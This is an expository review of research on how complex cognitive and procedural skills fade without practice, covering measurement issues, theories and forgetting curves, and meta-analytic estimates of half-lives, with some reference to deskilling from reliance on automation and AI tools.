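# How fast complex cognitive and procedural skills fade without practice

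## What skill decay is and how it is measured

Skill decay is the loss of an acquired skill after a period of little or no use. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1900s, when a few of them taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped, and years later tested how much skill they had kept. Armed forces became interested because reservists may go years between training and a call-up, and NASA because astronauts on long missions may have to fly a landing months after their last rehearsal. Hospitals are concerned about procedures that doctors learn once and seldom perform. A more recent case is people who work every day but leave the skilled part of their job to a machine, such as pilots who use autopilot or scientists who use software to do derivations and analysis.

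How fast a skill fades depends on the task, how well the person learned it and how much they still practice. It also depends a surprising amount on how researchers measure the loss.

### Train, wait, test again

In nearly all the experiments, people practise a task, are tested at the end of training, stop for a while, and then take the test again. The time between the end of training (or of regular use) and the later test is the retention interval. Some experimenters end the training as soon as a person first performs the task correctly. Others have people keep practising past that point, which psychologists call overlearning.

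A 1964 experiment by Koonce and colleagues is a simple example of how skill decay is measured. Ammons (1988) reexamined its data in *Long-term retention of a simple motor skill*. Nine groups practised for five minutes on a pursuit rotor, a turntable with a small metal target that the person tries to keep touching with a stylus. One group then continued without a break, while the others resumed after breaks of ten minutes to two years. The experimenters needed separate groups because a test is also practice, so someone tested after a month would come to the next test with more recent practice than someone who had not been tested.

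Every group that had a break did better on the second test than the group that had none, including the people who had been away for two years. Five minutes of unbroken practice had presumably tired people and pushed their scores below what they could really do. A researcher who uses a tired person's last score before the gap as the baseline will therefore underestimate decay.

The period without practice is harder to control outside the laboratory, because people think about the task, watch others do it, or do some of it themselves. Automation usually leads to partial disuse, in which a tool does most of the task but the person still supervises it or sometimes does the task unaided. Experiments that allow no practice during the gap therefore somewhat overstate how much skill such a person would lose, unless supervising has no value as practice.

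### Putting a number on the loss

Scores on a typing test and scores on a simulated landing have no common unit, so researchers convert both into an effect size, written d. This is the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose a group averages 80 points at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 10, and averages 70 a year later:

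d = (70 − 80) / 10 = −1

If the scores follow a bell curve, the person who stood exactly in the middle of the group now performs at about the 16th percentile of the group as it was when training ended. (On timed tasks a higher number is worse, so researchers flip the sign to keep a loss negative.)

Because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, it depends on how much trainees' scores vary as well as how far they fall. If a strict course had left the trainees' scores with a standard deviation of 2, the same ten-point fall would give d = −5, although nobody had forgotten any more. The value of d also doesn't show whether the remaining skill is good enough. With a pass mark of 75, a fall from 80 to 70 is serious, but a fall from 95 to 85 may not matter.

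It helps to compare the loss with the gain from training. If the same people scored 40 as beginners, training added 40 points, and a ten-point fall is a quarter of that gain. The half-life of the skill is the time it takes to lose half the gain, here the time until the average falls to 60. In units of d, the gain was 4, so the half-life is the time it takes to reach d = −2. This conversion requires a beginners' score, which many studies did not record.

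A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes from many studies to look for a common pattern. In the largest on this subject, the doctoral dissertation *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) gathered 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources and found an average loss of just under a tenth of a standard deviation per month. Individual studies vary widely around any such average, and a factor that changes how fast a skill decays is called a moderator.

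It is hard to tell which factors affect how well a skill is retained, because studies seldom differ in just one respect. An old finding is that people retain continuous tasks, such as tracking a moving target, better than step-by-step tasks, such as throwing a series of switches in order. For example, *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of retention research, cites a 1972 spaceflight simulation in which control of the vehicle held up moderately well for three months, while performance on the procedures had degraded strongly after one. But Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review written for NASA, rejected the idea that these are two kinds of task and argued that they differ largely in how organised they are. The parts of a tracking task are usually connected in space and time, unlike those of an arbitrary list of switches. If they are right, people should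 retain a long procedure with a clear logic better than its classification as a step-by-step task suggests.

### What the test measures

Psychologists separate declarative knowledge, the facts and rules a person can state, from procedural skill, the ability to carry out a task. A student may recite the rules for differentiating a function and still get the derivative wrong. Tatel's dissertation defines procedural skill more narrowly, as requiring skilled movement, which excludes reciting the steps or picking the right answer from a list. Its averages therefore come from skills like typing or inserting a breathing tube, and applying them to mental work requires assuming that mental skills decay similarly.

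Pilots use hand-eye skills to scan the instruments and move the controls, and cognitive skills to navigate, plan ahead and work out which system has failed. Studies of pilots who fly on autopilot suggest that these two kinds of skill fade at different rates.

Measured skill loss also depends on whether a test scores speed, accuracy or both. An analyst might once have finished twenty problems in an hour with two mistakes. After a year away, the analyst might finish fourteen with two mistakes, or twenty with six. A researcher who counts only mistakes would find no loss in the first case and a large loss in the second, although the underlying change could be identical. Tatel points out that a changed score may reflect a different choice between speed and accuracy, with no change in skill. Instructions can affect that choice, because "as fast as you can" and "avoid mistakes" encourage different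 strategies.

### The first trial after the gap, and the ones that follow

The early self-experiments that Tatel recounts are still among the longest on record. Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. He also had two people practise juggling for 42 days, tested them monthly for five months and again after 18 months, and brought one back after six years. L. B. Hill and colleagues practised typing daily for five months in the years before 1913. Hill tried again after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80.

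The results were consistent. On their first attempts after a gap, subjects usually performed below their old level, but they regained it in less time than they had originally needed to reach it. This recovery is called relearning. First attempts can therefore show that a skill has declined, while the speed of relearning shows that some of it remains.

The self-experiments are weak evidence about how fast skills fade. They involve one or two people, some of them the experimenter and all presumably keen. Swift's monthly juggling tests were also monthly practice. Hill's 50-year test came after retraining at 25 years, so the longest stretch without any typing was nearer 25 years than 50. The self-experiments do show that a person can get a low first score even when the skill is nearly intact.

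Larger studies have found the same pattern. Gardlin and Sitterley report that performance drops most on the first trial after the gap, and that people typically got back to their final training level in fewer than half as many trials as the original training took. Part of the initial drop comes from a need to warm up rather than from decay. People perform below their level at the start of almost any session, and Gawron cites a tracking experiment in which a one-minute rest was enough to produce the effect.

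Ammons's experiment shows how much measured decay can depend on when in the retest it is measured. He found 13 men who had practised on a pursuit rotor as students and were willing to return, and tested them after an average of 15.5 years. They practised for eight minutes, rested for five, and repeated this twice, as they had the first time. Two comparison groups, one of students and one of men the same age as the returners, did the same with a gap of one week. In their first eight minutes, the returning men started above a beginner's level but improved slowly and steadily, as a beginner does. After the five-minute rest, they performed at about the level of the men who had been away for a week.

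Ammons expressed the skill the men had retained as "savings", a percentage that can be calculated in several ways. One way is to measure the share of practice time saved. The men originally needed 17.3 minutes to reach their best score and now needed 8, so the savings were (17.3 − 8) / 17.3, or 54 percent. Other comparisons from the same 13 men gave quite different figures.

| What Ammons compared | Savings |
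|---|---|
| Practice time needed to reach the old best score | 54% |
| First minute back, against the first minute of the last original round | 63% |
| Whole first round back, against the whole last original round | 81% |
| Whole second round back, against the one-week groups | 94–95% |
| Best score in the second round back, against the one-week groups | 99–100% |

In an earlier experiment, Eysenck also found 63 percent on the first-minute measure, after a gap of only one year. His subjects had practised far more, so the match is weak evidence about the effect of time. But Ammons's own result varied by more than 40 percentage points depending on the measure. He argued that no learning had decayed, only the boost in performance that normally follows a short rest, though 13 men on a turntable task are thin evidence for that claim. The safer conclusion is that he would have reported a substantial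 loss if he had stopped testing after eight minutes.

*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar, modern self-experiment. Coauthor Denis Cousineau spent 74 one-hour sessions in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for unfamiliar shapes, then took up the task again 22 years later. His accuracy was well above 90 percent both times, so it was no use for measuring decay. His average response time had slipped to about its level in his 12th search session, but it quickly approached his old best. The extra time he needed for each additional shape in the display, a purer measure of the search itself, was close to its final level as soon as he resumed.

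The other case in that paper shows why memory researchers favour relearning as a test. Richard Atkinson memorised lists of adjectives for his dissertation experiments in 1954. Sixty-seven years later, without knowing that the words came from his dissertation, he relearned some in their old order and some in a scrambled order. He averaged 2.9 correct words for the old order and 1.6 for the scrambled one. Maxcey and colleagues call this result suggestive and do not run statistics on it because it comes from one person, which seems right.

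Fast relearning may not be proof of durable memory, though. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, described an experiment in which people steered a cursor whose motion the researchers had secretly skewed. Memories that lasted less than a minute were associated with faster relearning, even after nearly an hour of training meant to erase the original learning. Longer-lasting memories were associated with slower relearning, but these were the ones that predicted how much people retained a day later. The task was simple, however, and the intervals were short.

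Whether the first trial after a break matters more than later ones depends on the job. A pilot whose autopilot fails on approach gets only one attempt. A scientist with a free week to check a suspicious result has time to practice rusty skills, provided something has made the scientist suspect the result.

### Why people do badly when a tool is taken away

A researcher who has let an AI system write all of her statistical code for two years might do badly on a test without it for several reasons. Her skills may have decayed because she handed the work to a tool, which is called deskilling. She may also have stopped paying attention and started to skim, because the output was nearly always fine. Or she may never have learned to write the code, because the tool was already available when she started.

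The three explanations predict different things. If her skill decayed, there should be some record of her doing the work well before she started using the tool, and with practice she should improve faster than a beginner. If her attention or effort lapsed, a warning that the next analysis contains a mistake, or a cash prize for finding it, should restore most of her performance with no retraining. If she never learned, neither the warning nor the prize will help much, and she will need as long as any other novice to learn the work.

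In practice the causes occur together, and the first few minutes of a test are a poor guide to which one dominates, as Ammons's returning men showed. The most useful evidence is a score from before people had the tool. Without it, a skill that has decayed and one that was never learned look much the same on a single test. The length of exposure also helps identify the cause. If people use a tool for an hour and then do worse without it than people who never had it, reduced effort or missed learning is the more likely cause, because an hour is hardly long enough for an established skill to fade.

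### Verification skill

For science, the skill most at stake is verification, the ability to find errors in a result without relying on the tool that produced it. A physicist, for example, rederives a formula from its assumptions to check it. A reader notices that a paper reports an average of 3.47 for ten whole-number ratings, which is impossible because the average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. A referee sees that the doctors in a drug trial gave the drug to their healthier patients. An analyst traces a strange correlation to a spreadsheet in which someone sorted one column but not the others.

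These skills are cognitive and none depends on trained movement, so they fall outside Tatel's definition. They also draw on declarative knowledge. To catch the impossible average, a reader has to know the rule about whole numbers and think to apply it without being asked.

Verification is hard to test because part of the skill is noticing errors without being told to look for them. An experimenter can plant errors in a set of papers and count how many a person finds, but telling the person to look for errors leaves that part of the skill untested. The count alone can also mislead, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. A fair score needs both the share of planted errors the person finds and the share of sound results they wrongly reject.

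## Theories of why unused skills fade and the curves they predict

A retest measures how much of a skill a person has kept so far. Predicting their score several years later requires a curve of how the skill fades, and theories of forgetting differ on the shape of that curve and on whether time itself causes the loss. Psychologists developed most of these theories using lists of words and syllables, and only later tested them on tasks that resemble work.

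### Decay and interference

According to the simplest theory, trace decay, learning leaves a physical trace in the brain that deteriorates unless practice renews it. The loss then depends on how long ago the person last practised. The main rival theory is interference, in which other learning damages the trace or competes with it during recall. Under this theory, two people who stop practising for a year could lose very different amounts, depending on what else they learned that year.

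In 1924 Jenkins and Dallenbach had people learn nonsense syllables and then either sleep or stay awake until the test. If memories simply decay with time, both groups should have forgotten equally, but those who slept remembered more. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, recounts how this result nearly ended support for decay theory. That reaction was too harsh, since sleep might slow the decay or help repair it.

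In some studies, people forgot 20 percent of a list in a day, and in others nearly 80 percent. Underwood showed in 1957 that the number of lists people had already learned in the laboratory explained almost all of the difference, so earlier learning seemed to be the main source of interference. But when he and Ekstrand spread the earlier learning over four days, which is closer to how people learn in ordinary life, the effect disappeared.

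Wixted attributes most everyday forgetting to mental effort of almost any kind, which can disturb a new memory before it has had time to consolidate, or become resistant to disruption. In an experiment from 1900, Müller and Pilzecker gave people a second list of syllables either 17 seconds or six minutes after the first. An hour and a half later, the 17-second group remembered the first list worse than the six-minute group did. Skaggs found in 1925 that even algebra problems could impair memory of the original material, though studying similar material impaired it more.

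The evidence for this view is mixed. Wickelgren concluded in 1977 that later studies almost unanimously found no extra interference when the second list came sooner. Wixted replies that those studies made people learn competing answers to the same question, which is a different kind of interference, and did not control what they did during the days in between. The objection is fair, but it leaves much of the behavioural case dependent on experiments that lasted minutes.

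If consolidation works as Wixted describes, a skill used for ten years should be well past its most fragile period. Learning something similar could still interfere with recalling it. For example, an analyst who moves to a new programming language may find the old commands harder to recall than one who stops programming altogether.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Neither theory, in its simple form, explains why people relearn so quickly, as Hill did at the typewriter after 25 years. In 1992 Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed a "new theory of disuse", in which every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something now, as The Learning Scientists' *Retrieval Strength Vs. Storage Strength* explains. Storage strength is how thoroughly the person has learned it. Under this theory, storage strength only grows, while retrieval strength falls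 with disuse, more slowly when storage strength is high.

Yesterday's one-time password has high retrieval strength and almost no storage strength. A proof that a mathematician taught for years and then stopped teaching has low retrieval strength but high storage strength, so the mathematician may fail at the first attempt and still recover the whole argument within an hour.

The distinction also explains why a good score at the end of a course is a poor guide to later performance. Bjork and Bjork (2024), in *Science Behind Learning*, describe experiments in which people improved substantially during practice but showed little learning when tested after a delay or in another setting. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) likewise warns trainers that someone who meets a high standard on the last day may fall short of it some months later.

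The theory's weakness is that researchers cannot observe storage strength directly. They infer it from fast relearning and then use it to explain fast relearning. The theory also doesn't specify a rate of loss, so it cannot by itself predict how fast a skill will fade.

### How old and recent practice add up

ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, does supply numbers. Ritter, Baxter and colleagues (2010), in *Learning and Retention*, give its equation for the activation of a memory, which governs how quickly and reliably a person can recall it. Leaving out a constant that shifts every value equally, it is:

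B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

B is the activation, n is the number of times the person has practised, and t₁ to tₙ are the times since each practice. The exponent d sets the speed of decay and is usually about 0.5 (it is unrelated to the effect size d). Each practice adds a contribution that fades separately, and the natural logarithm, ln, compresses the total.

Suppose that someone practised ten times 100 days ago and once more yesterday, and then stops. With d = 0.5 and time in days, the contributions are:

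| Practice | Today | 100 days from now |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times, 100 days ago | 10 × 100^−0.5 = 1.00 | 10 × 200^−0.5 = 0.71 |
| Once, yesterday | 1 × 1^−0.5 = 1.00 | 1 × 101^−0.5 = 0.10 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| B, the logarithm of the total | 0.69 | −0.21 |

Today the single recent practice contributes as much as the ten old ones combined. Over the next 100 days, its contribution falls by 90 percent, while theirs falls by 29 percent. Activation can go below zero because only differences in B matter.

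The same arithmetic explains the warm-up effect. Very recent practice contributes a lot, but that contribution fades fast, so people start each session without it and regain it within a few trials.

Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, tested the equation over gaps of up to 14 months. Participants memorised facts such as the days and hours of two skydiving events. They then recalled the facts in some experiments and, in others, applied the rule behind them, such as "two days later and one hour earlier", to new cases. They worked through dozens of rounds a day for four days.

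In the longest test, eleven people returned to the recall task after an average of 380 days. Their average answer time rose from 5.6 seconds in the last session to 7.0 seconds, and their error rate rose from 2.1 to 14.2 percent. A day later they were back at 5.5 seconds and 1.7 percent. Anderson and colleagues applied the equation only to speed, and it fit the slowdown at the start of the session well.

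However, the equation fit only when a whole day between sessions counted as about ten rounds of practice, or 10 to 15 minutes. Psychological time therefore had to run more than 100 times slower outside the laboratory. Anderson and colleagues suggest that forgetting may depend on the number of similar events rather than on hours elapsed, and that fewer such events occur after a session ends. If they are right, interference is still part of the explanation, because it is built into how the equation measures time.

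The basic equation also copes poorly with the spacing effect, the finding that people retain more when they spread their practice out. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory built the Predictive Performance Equation to handle it, and Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*, describe how it combines elements of ACT-R and other models. Its core is a product:

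M = N^c × T^−d

M is again an activation, N is the amount of practice, c is a learning rate (usually 0.1) and T is the time since practice. With c at 0.1, doubling the practice raises M by only 7 percent if nothing else changes. Spaced practice lowers the decay exponent d. Five more equations calculate quantities such as T and d and convert M into a predicted score. Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark report validating the model on tasks ranging from learning word pairs to medical skills. But the model has several free parameters, so a trainer needs some of a learner's past scores before using it to predict the next one.

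### Why facts may fade before procedures

A skill mixes facts with habits, which the equations don't distinguish. *An Integrated Theory For Improved Skill Acquisition And Retention* (Kim, Ritter and Koubek, 2013) links forgetting to the three stages of skill learning that most theories propose. Ritter and Baxter's chapter describes the stages in detail.

A beginner works from declarative knowledge, stating the rules and reasoning from them slowly. With practice, the person combines facts into procedures but still has to recall some details. In the last stage the procedures run with little conscious control, and further practice only makes them faster.

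Skill in the declarative stage should fade quickly, and one forgotten fact can stop the whole task. Skill in the mixed stage should fade more slowly and unevenly, because some steps depend on facts more than others. The chapter describes procedural memory as "basically immune to decay", so a person who has reached the last stage should keep the skill even after forgetting how to explain it.

Even for experienced workers, some parts of a job may not reach the last stage. A fluent typist may still have to think about where rarely used symbols are. Pilots have to recall new radio frequencies on every flight, and seldom carry out emergency procedures often enough for them to become automatic. A statistician might fit a familiar model out of habit but have to recall, step by step, how to check for an unusual violation of its assumptions. On this account, the statistician would forget how to do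 the rare check before forgetting how to fit the model.

Anderson's experiments count against a sharp division between how facts and rules fade. When he and his colleagues fitted a model to data from four days of practice at recalling facts and at applying rules, giving the two tasks separate decay rates barely improved the fit. The participants applying rules never went more than a month without practice, so the rates might still diverge over longer gaps. Tatel's meta-analysis found that procedural skills decline on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they become immune to decay in the last stage of learning, unless many of the trainees hadn't reached that stage.

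Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter (2021), in *Predicting Learning and Retention of a Complex Task Using a Cognitive Architecture*, compared the theory with 30 people who did a 14-step spreadsheet task once a day for four days. The participants repeated the task after a further 6, 12 or 18 days and showed no catastrophic loss. A simulated user built in ACT-R did far worse, taking about 1,600 seconds after 12 days off, compared with about 1,300 on its first attempt. The simulation came closest to the human times when the researchers slowed its clock between sessions to a twenty-fifth of normal speed, but the correlation was still only 0.70.

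Clear stages did not appear either. Oury, Tehranchi and Ritter (2018) used an earlier version of the simulation in *Predicting Learning and Retention of a Complex Task* and found that the mixed stage began on the first trial and never completely ended. A pilot study by Ritter, Tehranchi and colleagues (2019), in *Testing a Complex Training Task*, fit the theory better. One student learned to find faults in a simulated radar, and her average time fell from 57.5 to 10.7 seconds over four sessions. Ten days later she averaged 13.0 seconds on the first five problems but 7.9 over all 20, because taking the test gave her more practice. This result comes from only one person after a short gap. The order in which the parts of a skill fade seems plausible, but there is little evidence that the last stage is permanent.

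### Three curves through the same point

Suppose that people have lost half of what they gained from training after six months. With t as the number of months since they stopped and R as the share of the gain that remains, three curves fit that fact:

- Linear: R = 1 − t/12, down to a floor of zero
- Exponential: R = 0.5^(t/6)
- Power: R = (1 + t)^−0.356

A linear curve means people lose the same number of points every month. An exponential curve means they lose the same fraction of what is left each month, and a power curve means that fraction shrinks over time.

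| Months without practice | Linear | Exponential | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 89% | 78% |
| 3 | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 24 | 0% | 6% | 32% |
| 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 23% |

A single half-life describes only the exponential. On this power curve the first halving takes six months and the second takes another 42.

Even when forgetting is exponential, "rate of forgetting" can mean different things. If two people have the same six-month half-life but start at 80 and 40 points, the first loses 40 points in six months and the second loses 20. The better-trained person therefore forgets faster in points but equally fast in proportion, and stays above any given pass mark for six months longer. Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, found four such meanings in use. These differences had led Slamecka and Loftus to draw opposite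 conclusions from the same studies about whether better learning slows forgetting.

A study with one retest cannot tell the curves apart, because all three can pass through two points. A few more tests in the first months may still not separate them. At three months the linear and exponential curves are only four points apart, while the average score of 30 people, with a standard deviation of 15 points, is uncertain by about five points either way. The power curve is a further ten points lower, but a slightly low baseline could hide much of that gap. If trainees were tired and scored 90 instead of 100 at baseline, true retention of 61 percent would be measured as 68 percent.

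The same small differences become large in a forecast. Suppose the power curve is correct and a researcher finds that people have kept 78 percent of a skill after one month. A straight line through that result reaches zero within five months. An exponential gives 5 percent after a year, when the true figure would be 40 percent.

A power curve's forecast also depends on the unit of time, because of the 1 in the formula that keeps the curve from rising to infinity at the start. If t is in days and the curve still passes through 50 percent at six months, the exponent becomes 0.133 and the curve predicts that people keep 42 percent after two years instead of 32 percent. Finding out which version is better would require data from very early or very late in the gap.

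### Which curve fits the evidence

The oldest argument against the exponential is a law that Adolf Jost proposed in 1897. If two memories are equally strong today but one is older, the older one will fade more slowly from now on. The ten old practices and the single recent one in the ACT-R example behave this way. If all memories faded exponentially at one rate, their age would make no difference. Wixted notes that brain injuries tend to damage recent memories more than old ones, and takes both this and Jost's law as signs of consolidation. Murre, Chessa and Meeter (2013), in *A Mathematical Model of Forgetting and Amnesia*, suggest a mechanism in which a memory weakens in one store while the brain copies it into more permanent ones.

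Direct comparisons have also favoured the power curve. In *On the Form of Forgetting*, Wixted and Ebbesen (1991) tested people on words and faces, and pigeons on a matching task. A power function fitted the results better than five other curves, including a linear and an exponential one.

However, averaging across people can produce a power-like curve even when no individual's curve has that shape. If two people forget exponentially, one with a half-life of 2 months and the other with a half-life of 18, their average retention is 46 percent after 6 months, 32 percent after 12 and 20 percent after 24. A single exponential that also reached 46 percent at 6 months would fall to 21 percent at 12 months and 4 percent at 24. The average curve flattens because the fast forgetter soon has almost nothing left, so nearly all later losses come from the slow forgetter.

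Anderson and colleagues guarded against this by refitting their equation to geometric averages, which do not create the illusion, and it still fitted well. *A Power-Law Model of Psychological Memory Strength in Short- and Long-Term Recognition* also reports power curves in individual people, though the task was recognising items from a list. The problem is less serious for a forecast about a whole profession, where the goal is to predict the average, than for a laboratory that depends on one person's skills.

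Larger surveys have not settled which curve fits best. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 functions to 210 published data sets. The best four were the logarithmic, the power and two curves based on the square root of time, and they fit almost equally well. Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, assembled 916 data sets and were surprised to find that the power function was not the most frequent best fit. Logarithmic, linear and exponential-power curves did better. The exponential-power curve is an exponential in the square root of time, so it also flattens out more than a plain exponential. In a substantial number of data sets, memory stayed level or improved.

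Most theories do not easily explain why a straight line fits well. Radvansky and colleagues point to earlier work in which it fitted well-learned material better, perhaps because people can reconstruct lost details from the rest. That might well apply to an expert who has forgotten a formula but can derive it. Wixted has argued that a straight line may reflect only the scale of the test. His 1990 paper shows how much the scale can matter. If recall scores are proportional to the square root of memory strength, a memory with a half-life of six months produces scores with a half-life of 12 months.

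A straight line can also summarize loss over the period researchers have measured, as when Tatel gives an average loss per month, but if extended far enough, it predicts retention below zero. For gaps of several years, the exponential curve is the more cautious of the two remaining choices, and the power curve has better support. Most of that support comes from studies of memory for facts, words and faces. Radvansky and colleagues excluded procedural memory, partly because it is unclear what proportion of a skill someone has "remembered".

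## Meta-analyses of skill loss over time

For skills, estimates of how much people lose over time come mainly from three meta-analyses.

Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the first meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, in 1998. They took 189 results from 53 articles and accepted almost any kind of task, from a simulated lunar landing to memorising nonsense syllables. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010) covered only training relevant to organisations and took 111 results from 35 manuscripts. Wang and colleagues published a version of it as a book chapter in 2013. It shares only eight articles with the 1998 meta-analysis.

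The third meta-analysis, Tatel's dissertation, covers skills that require movement. Tatel and Phillip Ackerman published the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 effect sizes, eight fewer than the dissertation.

### Loss after a week and after a year

The summary of the 1998 paper gives an average loss of d = −0.01 within a day of training and −1.4 after more than a year, but the averages in between don't decline steadily. Tatel tabulates them and repeats the 1998 calculation on sources from the same years, using only skills with a motor component. The brackets show how many results went into each average.

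| Time without practice | 1998 meta-analysis, all tasks | Tatel's rerun, motor skills, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 0.02 (3) | none |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

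(The 1998 column covers 178 results, not 189, which may be why its last figure is −1.27 instead of −1.4.)

Each row in the 1998 column comes from different experiments on different tasks, so the rows differ in much more than time. If they described a single skill, people would lose one and a half standard deviations in two weeks and regain more than half of that loss by the third month. The last row has only three results.

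The 1998 paper also reported a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and the size of the loss. Numbering the eight rows from one to eight and correlating those numbers with the averages gives the same −0.51, which may be how the figure was calculated. Without the first row, which has only three results, the correlation is −0.07. So the 1998 data are decent evidence that people lose skill within days, but almost no evidence of how the loss grows after that.

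The motor-skill column is easier to interpret. People lost little in the first week, but about 0.7 of a standard deviation between the second week and the third month, and more than one standard deviation after six months. The odd figure for 91–180 days comes from two results. The columns differ most in the first week, when the loss across all tasks was nearly eight times the loss for motor skills. Tatel suspects that tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables explain much of this difference.

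Wang found a smaller average loss, −0.38. The loss was −0.08 for gaps of less than a day and between −0.24 and −0.84 for longer gaps, again with no clear linear relationship to time. However, longer gaps were associated with greater loss in a regression that controlled for other factors. Wang included no gaps longer than 180 days, so the study can't be used to check the 1998 estimate for a year.

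The 1998 estimate is also easy to misread. Arthur and colleagues wrote that after a year the average participant performed at "less than 92%" of the earlier level, in a passage quoted in *Forgetting*, a post about the paper on the blog Bet On It. But an effect size can't be converted into a percentage of a score without the mean and standard deviation. If the average at the end of training was 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, a d of −1.4 means a fall to 66, or 83 percent of the old score. With a standard deviation of 2, it means a fall to 77.2, or 97 percent. The 92 percent seems to come from the bell curve, on which about 92 percent of people score above a point 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. It means that about 92 percent of the group scored higher at the end of training than the average person did after a year away, which is a much worse result than keeping 92 percent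 of a skill.

### From a monthly loss to a half-life

The two earlier meta-analyses sorted gaps in practice into uneven bands, so gaps of 190 and 360 days counted as the same. Tatel used meta-regression, which fits a line relating effect size to the actual length of each gap and gives more weight to more precise results. Tatel and a team of assistants screened 20,379 sources for studies in which adults took two objective tests at least a day apart. Where a study reported separate trials, Tatel used only the first one after the gap, to keep relearning out of the estimate.

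The analysis has separate lines for accuracy, speed and measures that mix the two. Tatel also estimated, in the same units, how much people had gained in training. The half-lives in the last column are those Tatel and Ackerman published.

| Measure | Loss where the line starts | Further loss per month | Gain from training | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.49 | 6.5 months |
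| Speed | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.89 | 13 months |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.06 | 2.47 | 11 months |

The half-life follows from the other three columns. For accuracy, with t in months, the line is:

d = −0.25 − 0.08t

Half of the training gain is 1.49 / 2 = 0.745, so people have lost half when:

t = (0.745 − 0.25) / 0.08 = 6.2 months

The published 6.5 is slightly higher, partly because 0.08 is rounded. People have lost the whole gain when t = (1.49 − 0.25) / 0.08 = 15.5 months, which matches Tatel's estimate of just over 15. They therefore lose the first half of the gain in about six months and the second half in about nine.

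The line starts at a loss of 0.25, although there should be no loss when there is no gap in practice. This is probably because people lose some skill quickly, or need to warm up, and a straight line cannot fit that early drop. The starting loss is a third of the loss needed to reach the half-life. Without it, the half-life for accuracy would be 9.3 months.

Tatel analysed a second, much smaller set of results separately because their effect sizes came from a different formula. Its 39 accuracy results give a starting loss of 0.07 and a further loss of 0.07 per month, so with the same training gain the half-life would be 9.6 months. This evidence is weaker because the monthly loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero and Tatel suspects that more of these results include relearning. Still, six to ten months is a fairer summary of the half-life for accuracy than 6.5 months.

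The monthly losses in accuracy and speed, 0.08 and 0.06, are close enough that chance could explain the difference, so the half-lives also don't show that accuracy fades twice as fast as speed. The half-lives are further apart partly because people had gained more speed than accuracy and so had more to lose. If the speed gain had been 1.49, the same as the accuracy gain, its half-life would be under ten months instead of 13.

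The comparison of gains with losses is also somewhat imprecise. Tatel had 829 accuracy results for loss but 560 for gain, so the two averages come from partly different studies. The effect sizes also use different standard deviations, because the gain compares beginners with trained people, while the loss compares trained people before and after the gap.

The loss doesn't depend on these complications. Tatel's trend line for accuracy reaches a loss of one standard deviation between nine and 12 months after training. By then, someone who finished training at the 90th percentile would have fallen to about the 61st percentile of the group's original scores.

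### Laboratory tasks and real ones

The average loss of 0.08 per month combines two quite different kinds of task. About a third of the accuracy results come from artificial laboratory tasks, such as tapping keys in a sequence or following a moving target. The rest come from tasks that people do outside the laboratory, including resuscitation, surgery, golf and driving. The appendix to Tatel's dissertation gives a regression that allows each group its own line:

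- Laboratory tasks: d = −0.13 − 0.16t
- Real-world tasks: d = (−0.13 − 0.20) + (−0.16 + 0.11)t = −0.33 − 0.05t

People doing real-world tasks lost more at first than people doing laboratory tasks, but afterwards they lost less than a third as much per month. The predicted losses are equal just before two months. After a year, the predicted loss is about 2.05 standard deviations on laboratory tasks and 0.93 on real-world ones. If people had gained 1.49 standard deviations in training on both, they would lose half of that gain in 3.8 months on laboratory tasks and 8.3 months on real-world ones, and the real-world gain would be gone after 23 months.

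The 8.3-month figure is rough because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes runs from 0.06 to 0.15. Even if the laboratory slope were exactly right, the loss on real-world tasks could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.01 per month, which puts the half-life between four months and more than three years. The data support a slower monthly loss of accuracy on real-world tasks but do not establish a precise rate. For speed, the difference was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

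The data are too limited to support reliable estimates for finer categories of task. Medical and dental tasks show a large starting loss of about 0.53, followed by 0.04 per month. Military and transport tasks show a starting loss of 0.22 and no further decline, while the line for sports rises slightly. Skills are unlikely to improve without practice, so these lines probably reflect a shortage of data on long gaps.

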